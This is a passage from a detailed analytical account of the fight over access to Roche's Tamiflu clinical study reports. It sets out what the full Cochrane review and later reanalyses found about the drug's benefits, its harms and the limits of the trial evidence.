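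In the same issue, Smith (2009) responded for Roche in *Roche replies to the authors of the Cochrane Review on oseltamivir*, writing that full reports on the ten trials would soon be available, behind a password, "for all bona fide scientific investigation". He also cited other evidence for the drug, including studies of patient records from Hong Kong and Canada that found fewer deaths.

### The 3,200 pages

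In January 2010 Roche released about 3,200 pages on the ten trials, much more than the excerpts and enough to reveal serious adverse events that the journal articles had left out. But each trial's study report has four or five modules, and Roche had provided only the first, which summarises the methods and results. The other modules were likely to contain the protocol with its amendments and the original analysis plan. Without those, a reviewer can't tell whether the company changed an outcome or an analysis partway through.

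The reviewers did not notice this at once, and in March 2010 they gave Roche the impression that they were satisfied. Most of the trials predated public registries, so the reviewers compiled their own list from regulators' documents, older reviews and company websites, and asked Roche to check it. They then widened their request from Kaiser's ten trials to every trial that fitted their review. They asked Roche for the reports five times between June 2010 and February 2011. Roche sent no more reports but gave reasons, which Doshi and colleagues later published with their replies. The main reasons are below.

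| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2009 | Another group already has the reports for a similar analysis. | Two groups can analyse the same data. |
| 8 Dec 2009 | The reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement. | It would have kept the data, and the agreement itself, secret. |
| 1 June 2010 | The reviewers seemed satisfied in March. | They had not yet realised that the reports were incomplete. |
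| 24 July 2010 | Roche must consider patients' and doctors' confidentiality, the law and feasibility. | These are valid concerns, but Roche never gave details. |
| 20 Aug 2010 | Patient confidentiality, data exclusivity and intellectual property limit what Roche can release. | Protocols and analysis plans hardly raise these problems, and Roche could anonymise personal data. |
| 20 Aug 2010 | Some reviewers lack independence, and they copy journalists into emails. | Roche gave no specifics when asked, and the press has a legitimate interest in a public health drug. |
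| 20 Aug 2010 | The reviewers should first submit a full analysis plan. | This is reasonable, and they sent one on 11 December. |
| 14 Jan 2011 | Many of the other trials only measured how healthy volunteers absorb the drug, and the rest are published or summarised online. | Articles and short summaries cannot replace the study reports that the review set out to examine. |
| 26 April 2011 | The reviewers have all the detail they need, and weighing benefits and risks is the regulators' job. | Reviewers decide what they need, and they share that job. |
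| 20 Jan 2012 | Regulators around the world have had access to the full data. | The EMA lacked full reports on at least 15 trials. |

Some of these reasons have merit. Asking for an analysis plan protects a company against people who search a large dataset for one bad result. The reviewers agreed and published their plan. Roche made no substantial comments on the plan and still withheld the reports.

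Patient confidentiality is also a real concern, because study reports contain listings and narratives about individual patients. That is a reason to black out parts of a document, but Roche was also withholding protocols, which contain no patient data. When the reviewers later received Tamiflu reports from the EMA with minimal redactions, they found no commercially sensitive information.

The confidentiality agreement is harder to judge. Such agreements are common when companies share patient data, and two Harvard researchers, Marc Lipsitch and Miguel Hernán, signed one with Roche. They received data sets for the ten trials, then the protocols and study reports, and concluded that Tamiflu does reduce complications treated with antibiotics. So Roche was willing to let outsiders analyse the trials on its own terms. But the version Jefferson received made everything disclosed under it confidential,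 and Cochrane reviewers have to show readers where their numbers come from. An agreement that protected only patients' identities might have suited both sides.

Roche's complaint about the press is partly fair. The reviewers were working with the BMJ and Channel 4 News, and Roche said the first requests for data came from the media. Smith wrote that the team had used a television company rather than "approaching the manufacturer directly". That doesn't fit Doshi's chronology, in which Jefferson was corresponding with Roche from September. Smith also revealed that Jefferson had been a paid consultant to Roche on influenza between 1997 and 1999. The reviewers' motives might be a reason to read their analysis sceptically, but a sceptical reader would also need the full reports to check it.

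The reviewers' strongest argument was that Roche had already publicly promised to provide the reports. They could also point out that GlaxoSmithKline, which makes zanamivir (Relenza), a rival drug of the same class, had offered them individual participant data.

### The European regulator's incomplete file

In early 2011 the reviewers wrote in their plan for a review of unpublished data (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2011) that regulators, unlike themselves, "have access to the whole data set". They also wrote that nobody could obtain study reports from regulators. Both statements soon proved wrong. The EMA had recently begun to release reports on request, and in 2011 it sent the group tens of thousands of pages on Tamiflu.

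Those reports had gaps too. The EMA did not hold the full study report for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never expressly asked Roche for one. Medical Xpress (2012), a news site that carried the BMJ's press release, reported that the agency admitted it had not asked for the rest, although it was legally entitled to. According to the French drug bulletin Prescrire, the EMA also refused to ask for the missing material after the reviewers pointed out the problem, and the reviewers complained to the European ombudsman.

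A regulator's file can be incomplete without anyone breaking a rule. Roche told the BMJ that it had met each agency's requirements and that further detail was available on request. The largest treatment trial, M76001, with just over 1,400 participants, was still recruiting when Roche closed the database for its original licence applications, so Roche submitted it later. Roche had agreed to complete other trials after approval. Each step is defensible, but the agency gets a complete file only if someone there keeps track of what is missing.

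Side-effect reports show a similar gap. By September 2007 Roche's own safety database contained 2,466 reports of neurological and psychiatric events in people taking Tamiflu, 562 of which the company classed as serious, while the FDA's public database had 1,805 reports of Tamiflu side effects of every kind. The likely explanation, according to Doshi, is that companies had to report a foreign case to the FDA only if they judged it both serious and unexpected, and about three quarters of all Tamiflu use was in Japan. In 2012 the EMA opened infringement proceedings against Roche over deficiencies in its safety reporting, including its handling of around 80,000 reports of suspected side effects, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

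When a company says that regulators have had access to all its data, then, it may mean only that it would have provided the data if they had asked. Cohen made this point against Roche, and added that the FDA had not independently analysed some of the data it did hold, including M76001. According to Roche, the World Health Organization (WHO), which had encouraged countries to stockpile antivirals, never asked for the unpublished data.

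The gaps in the EMA's set of reports undermine Roche's argument that outsiders had no need to check because regulators already had. They don't prove that the EMA was wrong about complications. The FDA took a stricter position because it demanded better proof of pneumonia, and a complete set of reports would not have given the EMA the missing X-rays.

### The campaign and the release

In their interim review, first published in January 2012, the reviewers used data from 25 trials of Tamiflu and zanamivir and set aside 42 others because of insufficient information or unresolved discrepancies. They drew no conclusion about whether Tamiflu reduces complications.

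In October 2012 the BMJ put the reviewers' correspondence with Roche, the CDC and the WHO on its website. The journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, appealed directly to John Bell, a member of Roche's board, in *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data* (Godlee, 2012). Roche rejected the criticism. It told the trade publication BioCentury (*Roche infectious news*) that it had provided 3,200 pages and that the researchers had declined to sign a confidentiality agreement for more. Both were among the reasons Roche had given in 2009 and 2010.

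The following month a Roche manager, Donald MacLean, wrote to the Cochrane group about "our debate on Tamiflu data". The reviewers replied that there could be no debate while Roche withheld the reports it had promised, according to Medical Xpress' *Release all Tamiflu data as promised, argue researchers* (2012). In March 2013 Roche again promised to provide the full reports. The reviewers were wary because the offer seemed to come with conditions, according to Medical Xpress' *Cochrane group skeptical about latest Roche pledges* (2013).

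Roche released 77 study reports on Tamiflu in 2013, by Prescrire's count, about four years after Jefferson's first request. When the reviewers published their full review on 9 April 2014, they also made public all 107 study reports it was based on, including those on zanamivir, according to a timeline by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM).

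## What the Tamiflu reports showed

The full review of April 2014 is based on study reports and regulators' comments, which total more than 160,000 pages for Tamiflu and Relenza together. It uses no results from journal articles because Jefferson and colleagues had found too many discrepancies between the articles and the longer records. One Tamiflu trial has a study report of 8,545 pages and a journal article of seven. No article contained the data on 60% of the patients in Roche's main placebo-controlled treatment trials (3,145 of 5,267).

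### From 83 trials to 20

The search found 139 possibly relevant Tamiflu studies, and the reviewers had study reports on 83 trials. Many of these were unsuitable for the review, for instance because they compared doses without a placebo or only measured how the body absorbs the drug. The reviewers screened 23 for completeness and consistency. To pass, a report had to describe the methods and results fully enough for someone to repeat the study, and its numbers had to agree with each other and with regulators' documents. The reviewers excluded three trials because they had only a synopsis or an incomplete report.

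The remaining 20 trials, all sponsored by Roche, had 9,623 participants. Of these, 6,574 had flu symptoms when they joined, and 3,049 took part in prevention trials. The reviewers used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counted everyone randomly assigned to Tamiflu or placebo, including people who turned out not to have influenza. Only three of the 15 treatment trials had recruited as many people as planned, which is one reason the intervals for rare events are wide.

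### The main results

| Outcome | Tamiflu compared with placebo (95% interval) | People treated for one to benefit or be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | | |
| Time to first relief, adults | 16.8 hours shorter (8.4 to 25.1) | |
| Time to first relief, healthy children | 29 hours shorter (12 to 47) | |
| Time to first relief, children with asthma | 5.2 hours longer (11.1 shorter to 21.4 longer) | |
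| Hospital admission, adults | Risk ratio 0.92 (0.57 to 1.50) | |
| Bronchitis, adults | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.01) | |
| Nausea, adults | 1.57 (1.14 to 2.15) | 28 harmed |
| Vomiting, adults | 2.43 (1.75 to 3.38) | 22 harmed |
| Vomiting, children | 1.70 (1.23 to 2.35) | 19 harmed |
| **Prevention** | | |
| Influenza with symptoms, individuals | 0.45 (0.30 to 0.67) | 33 benefit |
| Influenza with symptoms, households | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.44) | 7 benefit |
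| Headache | 1.18 (1.05 to 1.33) | 32 harmed |
| Psychiatric events | 1.80 (1.05 to 3.08) | 94 harmed |
| Kidney events | 3.17 (0.96 to 10.49) | 150 harmed |

In the last column, "28 harmed" means that one extra person has nausea for every 28 treated.

Adults on Tamiflu took 6.3 days to first feel relief from their symptoms, compared with about 7 days for adults on placebo. The full record confirmed this benefit, which the FDA had accepted in 1999 and called "modest".

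It is less clear whether the relief lasted, because three trials were inconsistent in handing out the second of the diary cards on which patients recorded their symptoms. Some patients who had recovered received one, while some who were still ill did not. Roche reran its analysis under several assumptions to allow for the gaps, but no one could fully reconstruct whether symptoms came back. An FDA reviewer had noticed the problem, which appears in the agency's files but not in the study reports. The reviewers downloaded 2,673 pages of these files from the FDA's website and made word clouds, which show frequent words in larger type, to see which topics came up most, and "diary" stood out.

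The study reports recorded hospital admissions inconsistently too, so the reviewers used a table that Roche sent them in late 2013. The best estimate is that admissions fell from about 1.8% to 1.7%. The confidence interval for the risk ratio has a lower end of 0.57, which just excludes the halving that the American pandemic plan of 2005 had predicted. That prediction was unsupported, but a halving remains possible among people who had influenza, because the analysis also includes people with other infections, whom a flu drug might not help.

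### Pneumonia, step by step

In the 11 trials that treated adults, the risk ratio for pneumonia was 0.55 (interval 0.33 to 0.90). The reviewers' figures imply that doctors recorded pneumonia in about 2.2% of people on placebo and 1.2% of people on Tamiflu, so 100 people would have to take the drug to prevent one recorded case (interval 67 to 451). On their face, these results support the claim that Tamiflu prevents pneumonia.

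The reviewers next looked for what the trials had counted as pneumonia, but none of the study reports defined it. The blank case report forms show that the doctor typically had to tick a box for whether the patient had reported any "sinusitis, otitis, bronchitis, other chest infection or pneumonia" and, if so, fill in a further form. The reviewers called such cases "self reported, investigator-mediated, unverified". That may understate the doctor's part, since a doctor could have listened to the patient's chest before completing the form, but the study reports don't show whether any did.

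The further form came in two versions. Six of the 11 trials used a general, one-page form for any new illness or side effect, and they supplied 55% of the pneumonia cases. The other five used a more detailed form with space for test results such as chest X-rays. The reviewers compared the two sets of trials, first among adults being treated and then more widely:

| Trials | General form | Detailed form |
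|---|---|---|
| Tamiflu, treatment of adults | 0.44 (0.22 to 0.88) | 0.69 (about 0.3 to 1.4) |
| Tamiflu, all studies | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Tamiflu and Relenza, all 32 studies | 0.51 (0.35 to 0.75) | 1.01 (0.69 to 1.47) |

The last row also counts two Relenza trials that required an X-ray as having a detailed diagnosis. The 0.69 applies only to adults who already had flu symptoms, while the 0.93 also includes trials in children and prevention trials. Tamiflu made no measurable difference to pneumonia in children (risk ratio 1.06, interval 0.62 to 1.83), which probably helps explain why the 0.93 is closer to 1.

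Across all 32 studies, the difference between the two kinds of form was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The reviewers took this as evidence that the apparent benefit depends on how a trial diagnosed pneumonia. That is plausible but not proven, because companies did not choose the forms at random, and trials with different forms may also have had different kinds of patients. The evidence is much weaker in the adult treatment trials alone. A rough test of whether 0.44 and 0.69 differ, based on the published intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.4. A significant result in six trials and a non-significant one in five are not enough to show that the two sets disagree.

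One argument in Tamiflu's favour is that if doctors diagnose pneumonia equally badly in both groups, their errors usually obscure a real benefit rather than create a false one. To create a false benefit, the errors would have to differ between the groups. The drug's effect on symptoms could cause that, because a patient whose cough and fever ease sooner is less likely to complain of a chest infection, and the doctor is less likely to suspect one. The reviewers favoured this explanation. Patients or doctors could also have guessed who was taking the drug, since the caps of the Tamiflu and placebo capsules looked different in 11 of the 20 trials.

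No Tamiflu treatment trial reported results for pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. Two trials of Relenza did, and their combined risk ratio was 1.02, with a wide interval (0.35 to 3.02). The reviewers also looked at complications that were serious or made someone leave a trial, since doctors were more likely to have investigated these properly. The risk ratio for these in adults taking Tamiflu was 0.91, and the interval was also wide (0.40 to 2.06). The trials therefore did not establish whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia.

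The result for bronchitis was borderline. The confidence interval for adults in the main results only just includes 1, and a fixed-effect calculation, which assumes that the drug's effect is the same in every trial, gave a significant reduction. The European label refers mainly to bronchitis, so its claim may be right, though the trials did not define bronchitis either.

The study report for one important trial, WV15670, wrongly describes complications that needed antibiotics as an outcome chosen in advance. The final protocol does not list such illnesses or link complications to antibiotics.

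The FDA's letter to Roche of 14 April 2000 dealt with complications as well as symptoms, though the trade press summarised it as a complaint about symptoms. It cited a Roche claim, quoted by Jefferson and colleagues, that Tamiflu cut secondary complications by 45%. The FDA called such claims misleading because substantial evidence did not support them. The disclaimer about bacterial complications on the American label dates from November 2000.

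### Why an "infected" subgroup can mislead

Roche's treatment trials enrolled people with flu-like symptoms, and laboratory tests later showed who had influenza. One sign of infection was a nose or throat sample that grew the virus. Another was a fourfold rise in antibodies, the proteins the immune system makes against a virus, between the start of the trial and a second blood test some weeks later. Roche's main analyses and the article by Kaiser and colleagues covered only the people who met the definition of infection. The European label's figures match that article's 2,413 patients exactly.

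If researchers select a subgroup by something fixed before treatment, such as age or a virus sample taken on the first day, it keeps the balance created by random assignment, but it can lose that balance if the drug affects who qualifies. The study reports suggest that Tamiflu affected who counted as infected. Fewer adults on Tamiflu had a fourfold rise in antibodies (risk ratio 0.92, interval 0.86 to 0.97), a difference of about 5 percentage points. Fewer also met the overall definition of infection (risk ratio 0.95, interval 0.91 to 0.99).

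An invented trial shows how this can distort a result. Suppose 1,000 people take the drug and 1,000 take placebo. In each group, 700 people have influenza, and 28 of them get pneumonia. The drug does not prevent pneumonia, but it keeps 35 infected people from producing enough antibodies to be counted as infected.

| Who are the 35? | Pneumonia on drug | Pneumonia on placebo | Apparent risk ratio |
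|---|---|---|---|
| Frail people, 5 of whom got pneumonia | 23 of 665 | 28 of 700 | 0.86 |
| People with mild illness, none with pneumonia | 28 of 665 | 28 of 700 | 1.05 |

The bias can go either way, and its size is limited. If the drug had no effect, about 13 of the 35 missing people would need to have had pneumonia to produce a ratio of 0.55, which is hard to believe. The actual figure of 0.55 came from everyone treated, so this problem doesn't affect it. The subgroup problem weakens Kaiser's analysis and the European label's claim but isn't enough to dismiss them.

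The reviewers began to suspect a problem with antibodies while reading the study reports, after publishing their plan, so the result needs more caution than one they had planned to test. Still, it conflicts with Roche's statement that Tamiflu does not affect antibody production. Roche had compared average antibody levels only among infected participants, a group that leaves out many of the people whose antibodies failed to rise. The reviewers say the FDA also appears to have missed the imbalance between the groups.

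Analysing everyone dilutes the measured effect of Tamiflu, because the drug works only against influenza and some participants did not have it. The reviewers replied that doctors often prescribe Tamiflu without testing, so the diluted effect is closer to what patients can expect. Roche rejected the review's conclusions and called its methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*.

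Jefferson and colleagues also argued that the trials do not fit the companies' claim that the drugs work by attacking the influenza virus. They thought Tamiflu might instead ease symptoms by damping the immune response. Part of their evidence came from Relenza, which shortened symptoms by 0.67 days in infected people and 0.52 days in uninfected people. They couldn't make the same comparison for Tamiflu because its study reports did not give results for uninfected people. Their explanation is therefore no better established than the one they criticised, and *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* records that Roche-sponsored researchers reject it.

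### The household trial

The World Health Organization's plan for containing a new pandemic depended on Tamiflu stopping people from infecting each other. Roche concluded that it did so from trial WV15799, in which one member of each household had flu and the others took either Tamiflu or placebo for seven days. Among 405 participants, the drug cut symptomatic flu by about four fifths.

To show that Tamiflu makes a sick person less infectious, a trial has to give it to sick people and measure whether they pass on less virus. In this trial, the first person to fall ill in each household received only paracetamol. The trial also tested for virus in the nose only when someone had symptoms, so it could miss people who were infected but didn't feel ill. The main analysis excluded about 55% of participants. The results do suggest that healthy people who take Tamiflu are less likely to become ill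 after exposure. The claim that it reduces transmission was unsupported, and the FDA never approved it for that purpose.

Even the results on prevention depend on what counts as influenza. The study reports of the prevention trials contain eight definitions of laboratory-confirmed influenza and none of influenza-like illness. The reviewers defined influenza-like illness as any two of eight common symptoms and found almost no difference between Tamiflu and placebo (risk ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.06). This doesn't contradict the benefit against influenza, because many other viruses cause the same symptoms, but people who take the drug to avoid feeling ill in winter are unlikely to benefit much.

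### An active placebo?

Unlike the journal articles, the study reports listed the placebo's ingredients, which included dehydrocholic acid and a calcium phosphate. Both can upset the stomach, and a placebo that causes side effects makes a drug look safer than it is. The reviewers suggested this as one possible reason why adults on Tamiflu had less diarrhoea than those on placebo (risk ratio 0.67, confidence interval 0.46 to 0.98).

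An FDA reviewer had offered another explanation, that influenza can cause diarrhoea and Tamiflu was treating it. In the prevention trials, according to the Japanese regulator's file, 49 of 986 people on Tamiflu had diarrhoea, compared with 38 of 973 on placebo. Jefferson and colleagues considered these figures inconsistent with the FDA's explanation, but the figures seem to fit it quite well. Few people in the prevention trials had influenza, so there was little flu-related diarrhoea for the drug to relieve. If the placebo had been causing diarrhoea, the placebo group should have had more of it than the Tamiflu group in these trials too, assuming that the capsules were the same. The ingredients give reason to doubt that the placebo was inert, but they don't show that it harmed anyone.

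### Harms that the articles left out

Doshi and colleagues could learn only from the study reports that some journal articles had left out serious adverse events. Leaving events out is not the same as stating that none happened. The drug may not have caused them, but readers of those articles could not judge for themselves whether it had.

The study reports are also an imperfect record of harm. In trial WV15671, a single symptom that returned after the flu had cleared counted as an adverse event, but two or more counted as a secondary illness and were left out of the table of adverse events. Side effects that resemble flu, such as headache, were therefore easy to miss. The prevention trials are more informative because most participants were not ill.

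In those trials, Tamiflu caused more headaches, and the number rose with the dose. The evidence on psychiatric events is weaker. The increase during treatment was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The reviewers then added events from the period after treatment, which produced the risk ratio of 1.80 in the table above. Adding data after a borderline result makes a false positive more likely. The result for kidney events was also borderline, and became significant only with a different statistical method. Jefferson and colleagues list both psychiatric and kidney events among the drug's harms without qualification, but these figures are too weak to justify that.

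They found further support for a psychiatric effect in two treatment trials that tested two doses. In the two trials combined, 3 of 439 people on placebo had a psychiatric event, compared with 1 of 448 on the standard dose and 9 of 447 on double the dose. The trend is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from the double dose, which patients would not normally take.

The Japanese regulator's file suggests that more serious events may also have been missed. Its combined tables for the prevention trials include psychotic and suicidal events, but those for the individual trials show few psychiatric events of any kind. The reviewers counted eight suspected serious cases on Tamiflu and one on placebo, during and after treatment. They had chosen which events to group together, and they called the analysis preliminary. These numbers justify a warning and further study. They do not support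 the conclusion of a 2008 review by Toovey and colleagues, which found no link between Tamiflu and such events.

In one record that the reviewers could check in more detail, an elderly participant in a prevention trial became severely confused on day 27 and went into hospital. The confusion cleared after the patient stopped taking the capsules and returned a few days after they resumed. That sequence is better evidence of a drug effect than a single episode would be. The study report had classified the first episode as "mental impairment". The reviewers found errors of this kind by comparing the summary tables with the individual patient listings, and the journal that had published the trial later printed a correction.

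Two people taking Tamiflu in the prevention trials died, and both had acute kidney failure while on treatment. The study reports list only one of the two kidney failures as an adverse event, which shows that a table of adverse events can omit a serious one. The deaths don't show that Tamiflu was dangerous, because the reported causes were other illnesses and two people on placebo also died.

In September 2000, FDA inspectors visited sites of the main prevention trial in adults and found problems that arose before anything reached the study report. In a letter afterwards, the agency cited a failure to tell Roche about serious harms. It also objected to a consent form that promised participants $300 for completing the trial and nothing if they left for personal reasons. Such terms could keep people in a trial despite side effects. The FDA still accepted the trial's data, and the reviewers did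 not know whether other sites had used the same form.

### Findings by document

| Claim or assumption | Document that tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tamiflu shortens symptoms | Study reports | Confirmed |
| The relief lasts | FDA medical review | Unsupported |
| Tamiflu prevents pneumonia | Blank case report forms | Unsupported |
| Tamiflu halves hospital admissions | Roche's table from late 2013 | Unsupported |
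| Tamiflu stops people from passing on flu | Study report of the household trial | Unsupported |
| Tamiflu has no psychiatric effects | Study reports and the Japanese regulator's file | Unsupported |
| The placebo was inert | Study reports | Unsupported |
| The articles gave a full account of serious events | Study reports | Reversed |
| Tamiflu does not affect antibodies | Results in the study reports | Probably reversed |
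| Trial WV15670 defined its complications in advance | Trial protocol | Reversed |
| The confused patient had "mental impairment" | Patient listings | Reversed, with a published correction |

The clear reversals all concern what happened in a trial or how someone recorded it, not what the drug does to patients.

### What the full reports still lacked

Jefferson and colleagues expected a complete study report to answer any question about how a trial was run. If a report did not explain how the trial had assigned people at random, for example, they rated the trial as at high risk of bias rather than "unclear". Half of the 20 Tamiflu trials received the high-risk rating on that point. The rule is strict, because a trial may have assigned people properly even if its report doesn't explain how.

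Other gaps made it hard to tell whether Roche had changed its plans after seeing results. Of the Tamiflu reports, only the one for M76001, the largest treatment trial, included the original protocol. Some reports contained amendments dated after the trial had ended. The reports also lacked statistical analysis plans and clear dates for when the company learned who had taken the drug. The reviewers had no minutes from the safety monitoring committees and incomplete data on how much paracetamol participants had taken, which matters in a trial that measures relief from fever and aches.

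The most important missing documents were the completed case report forms. The reviewers had only blank copies, which show what a doctor could record but not what any doctor did. The detailed form had space for an X-ray result, but the study reports do not give the number of patients with suspected pneumonia who had an X-ray, or the results. Some doctors may have left the space empty, and a careful doctor using the general form may have written a result in the margin. Sorting the trials by form is therefore only a rough substitute for sorting the patients by how well their pneumonia was confirmed, which would require the completed forms.

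## The dispute over the Tamiflu findings and where it stands

Roche rejected the full Cochrane review within a day of its publication in April 2014. In October it sent a 69-page response. This was too long for the Cochrane Library's comment system, so Cochrane posted the whole document and later added the reviewers' March 2015 reply. According to CEBM (2014), Roche wrote that the reviewers had made "basic errors" in judging whether the drug works, had read too much into limited safety data and had "wholly ignored certain types of data".

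Roche's statement in April had already named two kinds of data that the reviewers did not use. One was patient-level data that Roche said it had made available to them (Genentech, *Response to Cochrane’s Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data*). The other was a study of nearly 30,000 hospital patients from the 2009 pandemic, which Roche said showed a 19% lower risk of death with treatment (CPhI Online, *Roche statement regarding the Cochrane report on Tamiflu*). The reviewers had excluded studies of this kind on principle. They replied to similar criticism in the *Lancet* that such studies can answer many questions, including about harms, but are more prone to bias than randomised trials.

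The charge about safety data has some merit. A volunteer statistician who checked the review for Science Media Centre's *Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza* found its main claims broadly justified but the evidence for psychiatric and kidney harms weak. The statistician also noted that the reviewers' summary described the benefits as small without saying the same of the harms, and mentioned the lack of benefit in children with asthma but omitted the benefit in other children. Two risk-communication experts, Jody Lanard and Peter Sandman, similarly complained in Nature's *Tamiflu report comes under fire* that the press release had described a gain of 17 hours as "just half a day".

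### Were the trials too small?

Several influenza specialists accepted the review's results but disputed their relevance. Jonathan Nguyen-Van-Tam and two colleagues wrote in the *Lancet* that the trials had studied mostly healthy people with mild illness and "were not designed or powered to assess effect on severe illness". Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, told *Pulse* that rates of flu-like illness were low in the years when most of the trials took place, so the trials might have picked up only moderate effects.

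A rough calculation supports the argument that the trials were too small to rule out a modest effect on hospital admissions. About 1.8% of adults on placebo were admitted. If Tamiflu reduced that by a quarter, to 1.35%, a trial would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Cochrane comparison of admissions had about 4,400 people in total. Deaths were much rarer than admissions, so detecting a similar proportional reduction in deaths would require an even larger trial.

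This is a good argument against treating the review as proof that Tamiflu doesn't prevent severe illness, but it doesn't support the claim that the drug does. Roche had based its own claims about complications and hospital admissions on the same trials, so if they were too small to support Cochrane's conclusions, they were also too small to support Roche's.

### The hospital patients

The specialists pointed instead to observational evidence, which comes from patients whose doctors decided whether to treat them. The main source is the pandemic study that Roche cited, a 2014 analysis by Stella Muthuri and colleagues that Roche funded. It combined individual data on more than 29,000 hospital patients from 78 studies. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that among adults who started treatment within 48 hours of falling ill, the odds of death were half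 those of untreated adults (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.37 to 0.67).

The raw figures show no such benefit. According to a letter reproduced by CEBM (2014), 1,825 of 18,803 treated patients died (9.7%), compared with 959 of 10,431 untreated patients (9.2%). The benefit therefore depends entirely on statistical adjustment. Adjustment is reasonable because doctors may give the drug to the sickest patients first, which would make it look worse than it is, but the result is reliable only if the adjustment is done well.

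Comparing death rates in treated and untreated patients can make a useless drug look effective, because patients have to live long enough to receive it. Suppose 110 people enter hospital and the drug does nothing. Ten die on the first day, before anyone is treated. Doctors then treat 50 of the remaining 100, and five people die in each group of 50. The ten early deaths count as untreated, so mortality is 5 of 50 (10%) among the treated and 15 of 60 (25%) among the untreated. The drug seems to cut the death rate by more than half.

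The usual remedy is to count a patient's days before the first dose as untreated time. Muthuri and colleagues tried to do this, but three of the Cochrane reviewers, Mark Jones, Chris Del Mar and Rokuro Hama, wrote that this part of the analysis "seems to be wrong". Muthuri's group reanalysed the data with other methods and reported that the association with survival remained.

Smaller studies have similar results and similar weaknesses. In a Hong Kong study of 754 hospital patients, mostly elderly, the risk of death at any given time was about 73% lower with treatment. A later analysis by the pandemic group, *Impact of neuraminidase inhibitors on influenza A(H1N1) pdm09-related pneumonia* (Muthuri, 2016), is less favourable. Early treatment of hospital patients did not reduce the likelihood of pneumonia compared with no treatment. Among patients with pneumonia, those treated early were less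 likely to die than those treated late (odds ratio 0.70, interval 0.55 to 0.88).

*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir* offers an explanation for how a drug that saves outpatients less than a day of symptoms could halve deaths in hospital. In mild illness, the amount of virus may have peaked by the time a patient takes the first capsule, whereas severely ill patients carry more virus for longer. This is plausible, but only a randomised trial in hospital patients could test it properly.

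### A second analysis of Roche's trials

In January 2015 the *Lancet* published a new analysis of the outpatient trials themselves. Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, used individual participant data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 adults. Their main results cover the roughly two thirds of participants who had influenza:

| Outcome, infected adults | Tamiflu | Placebo | Effect (95% interval) |
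|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to relief of all symptoms | 97.5 hours | 122.7 hours | 25.2 hours shorter (16.0 to 36.2) |
| Chest complications treated with antibiotics | 4.9% | 8.7% | Risk ratio 0.56 (0.42 to 0.75) |
| Hospital admission for any cause | 0.6% | 1.7% | Risk ratio 0.37 (0.17 to 0.81) |

They also confirmed that Tamiflu causes nausea and vomiting, and found no effect on psychiatric disorders.

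Roche funded the study through a foundation, the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science (MUGAS). The article's acknowledgments, quoted by CEBM (2015), disclose an unrestricted grant from Roche and state that neither the company nor the foundation had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish. The university's press release, London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions* (2015), names only the foundation as funder. Jefferson complained that the *Lancet*'s press release did the same.

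Carl Heneghan, another of the Cochrane reviewers, cited a survey of reviews of these drugs. Seven of the eight assessments by researchers with financial conflicts of interest were favourable, compared with five of 29 by researchers without them. That is a reason to examine the methods closely, and the disagreements are specific enough to do so. Heneghan and Jefferson set out these disagreements in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new meta-analysis investigating effectiveness and side-effects of Tamiflu (oseltamivir)*.

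Jefferson said the article contained no new data on complications or admissions, only a different interpretation. He also pointed out that Dobson and colleagues had apparently not read the clinical study reports. The Cochrane reviewers had not used the individual data, so each group lacked useful information. An analyst can use individual data to separate infected from uninfected people, but a database entry of "pneumonia" doesn't show how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

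### Population or definition?

The two analyses differ in whom they counted and in which diagnoses they trusted. How much each difference matters depends on the outcome.

The two analyses differ on symptoms mostly because they included different patients. Dobson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 25.2 hours in people with influenza, but by 17.8 hours when they included everyone treated, which is close to Cochrane's 16.8. Including people without influenza therefore accounts for about 7.4 of the 8.4 hours between the two main results. The remaining hour may reflect a difference in the outcome measured, since Cochrane used the time to first relief.

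Admissions take more working out. Cochrane's risk ratio for all adults was 0.92 (interval 0.57 to 1.50), far from 0.37. Suppose Tamiflu really did reduce admissions to 0.37 of the placebo rate in infected people and did nothing for the others:

- In Cochrane's comparison, 32 of 1,731 people on placebo went into hospital, or 1.85%.
- Two thirds of participants were infected, with a placebo rate of 1.7%, so the rate among the uninfected would have to be about 2.15%.
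- The expected rate for everyone on Tamiflu is then 0.67 × 0.63% + 0.33 × 2.15% = 1.13%.
- The expected risk ratio for everyone is 1.13/1.85 = 0.61.

The difference in population therefore explains the change from 0.37 to 0.61, a little over half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from chance and differences in methods and included trials. The outcome definition matters little because both groups counted hospital admissions. The two results are also compatible, since 0.61 lies inside Cochrane's confidence interval.

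Neither result is strong. Dobson's rests on 31 admissions, nine on Tamiflu and 22 on placebo, and admissions were a secondary outcome. The Cochrane reviewers also objected that Tamiflu affects who counts as infected. The NHS summary *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* puts the infected share at 66% on Tamiflu and 68% on placebo, which suggests that roughly 50 infected people were missing from the Tamiflu group. About 19 of those 50 would have had to be admitted to account for the whole difference in admissions. That is very unlikely, so the more serious worry is that the difference arose by chance.

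The dispute over chest complications is mainly about how to define them, and especially whether to trust unconfirmed diagnoses. Cochrane's risk ratio for pneumonia among all adults was 0.55, almost the same as Dobson's 0.56 for chest complications among infected adults, although much of Dobson's total was bronchitis. Heneghan noted that Dobson and colleagues said the diagnoses were based on participants' reports and doctors' judgment. Also requiring an antibiotic prescription does not fix this, because doctors often prescribe antibiotics for bronchitis without good reason.

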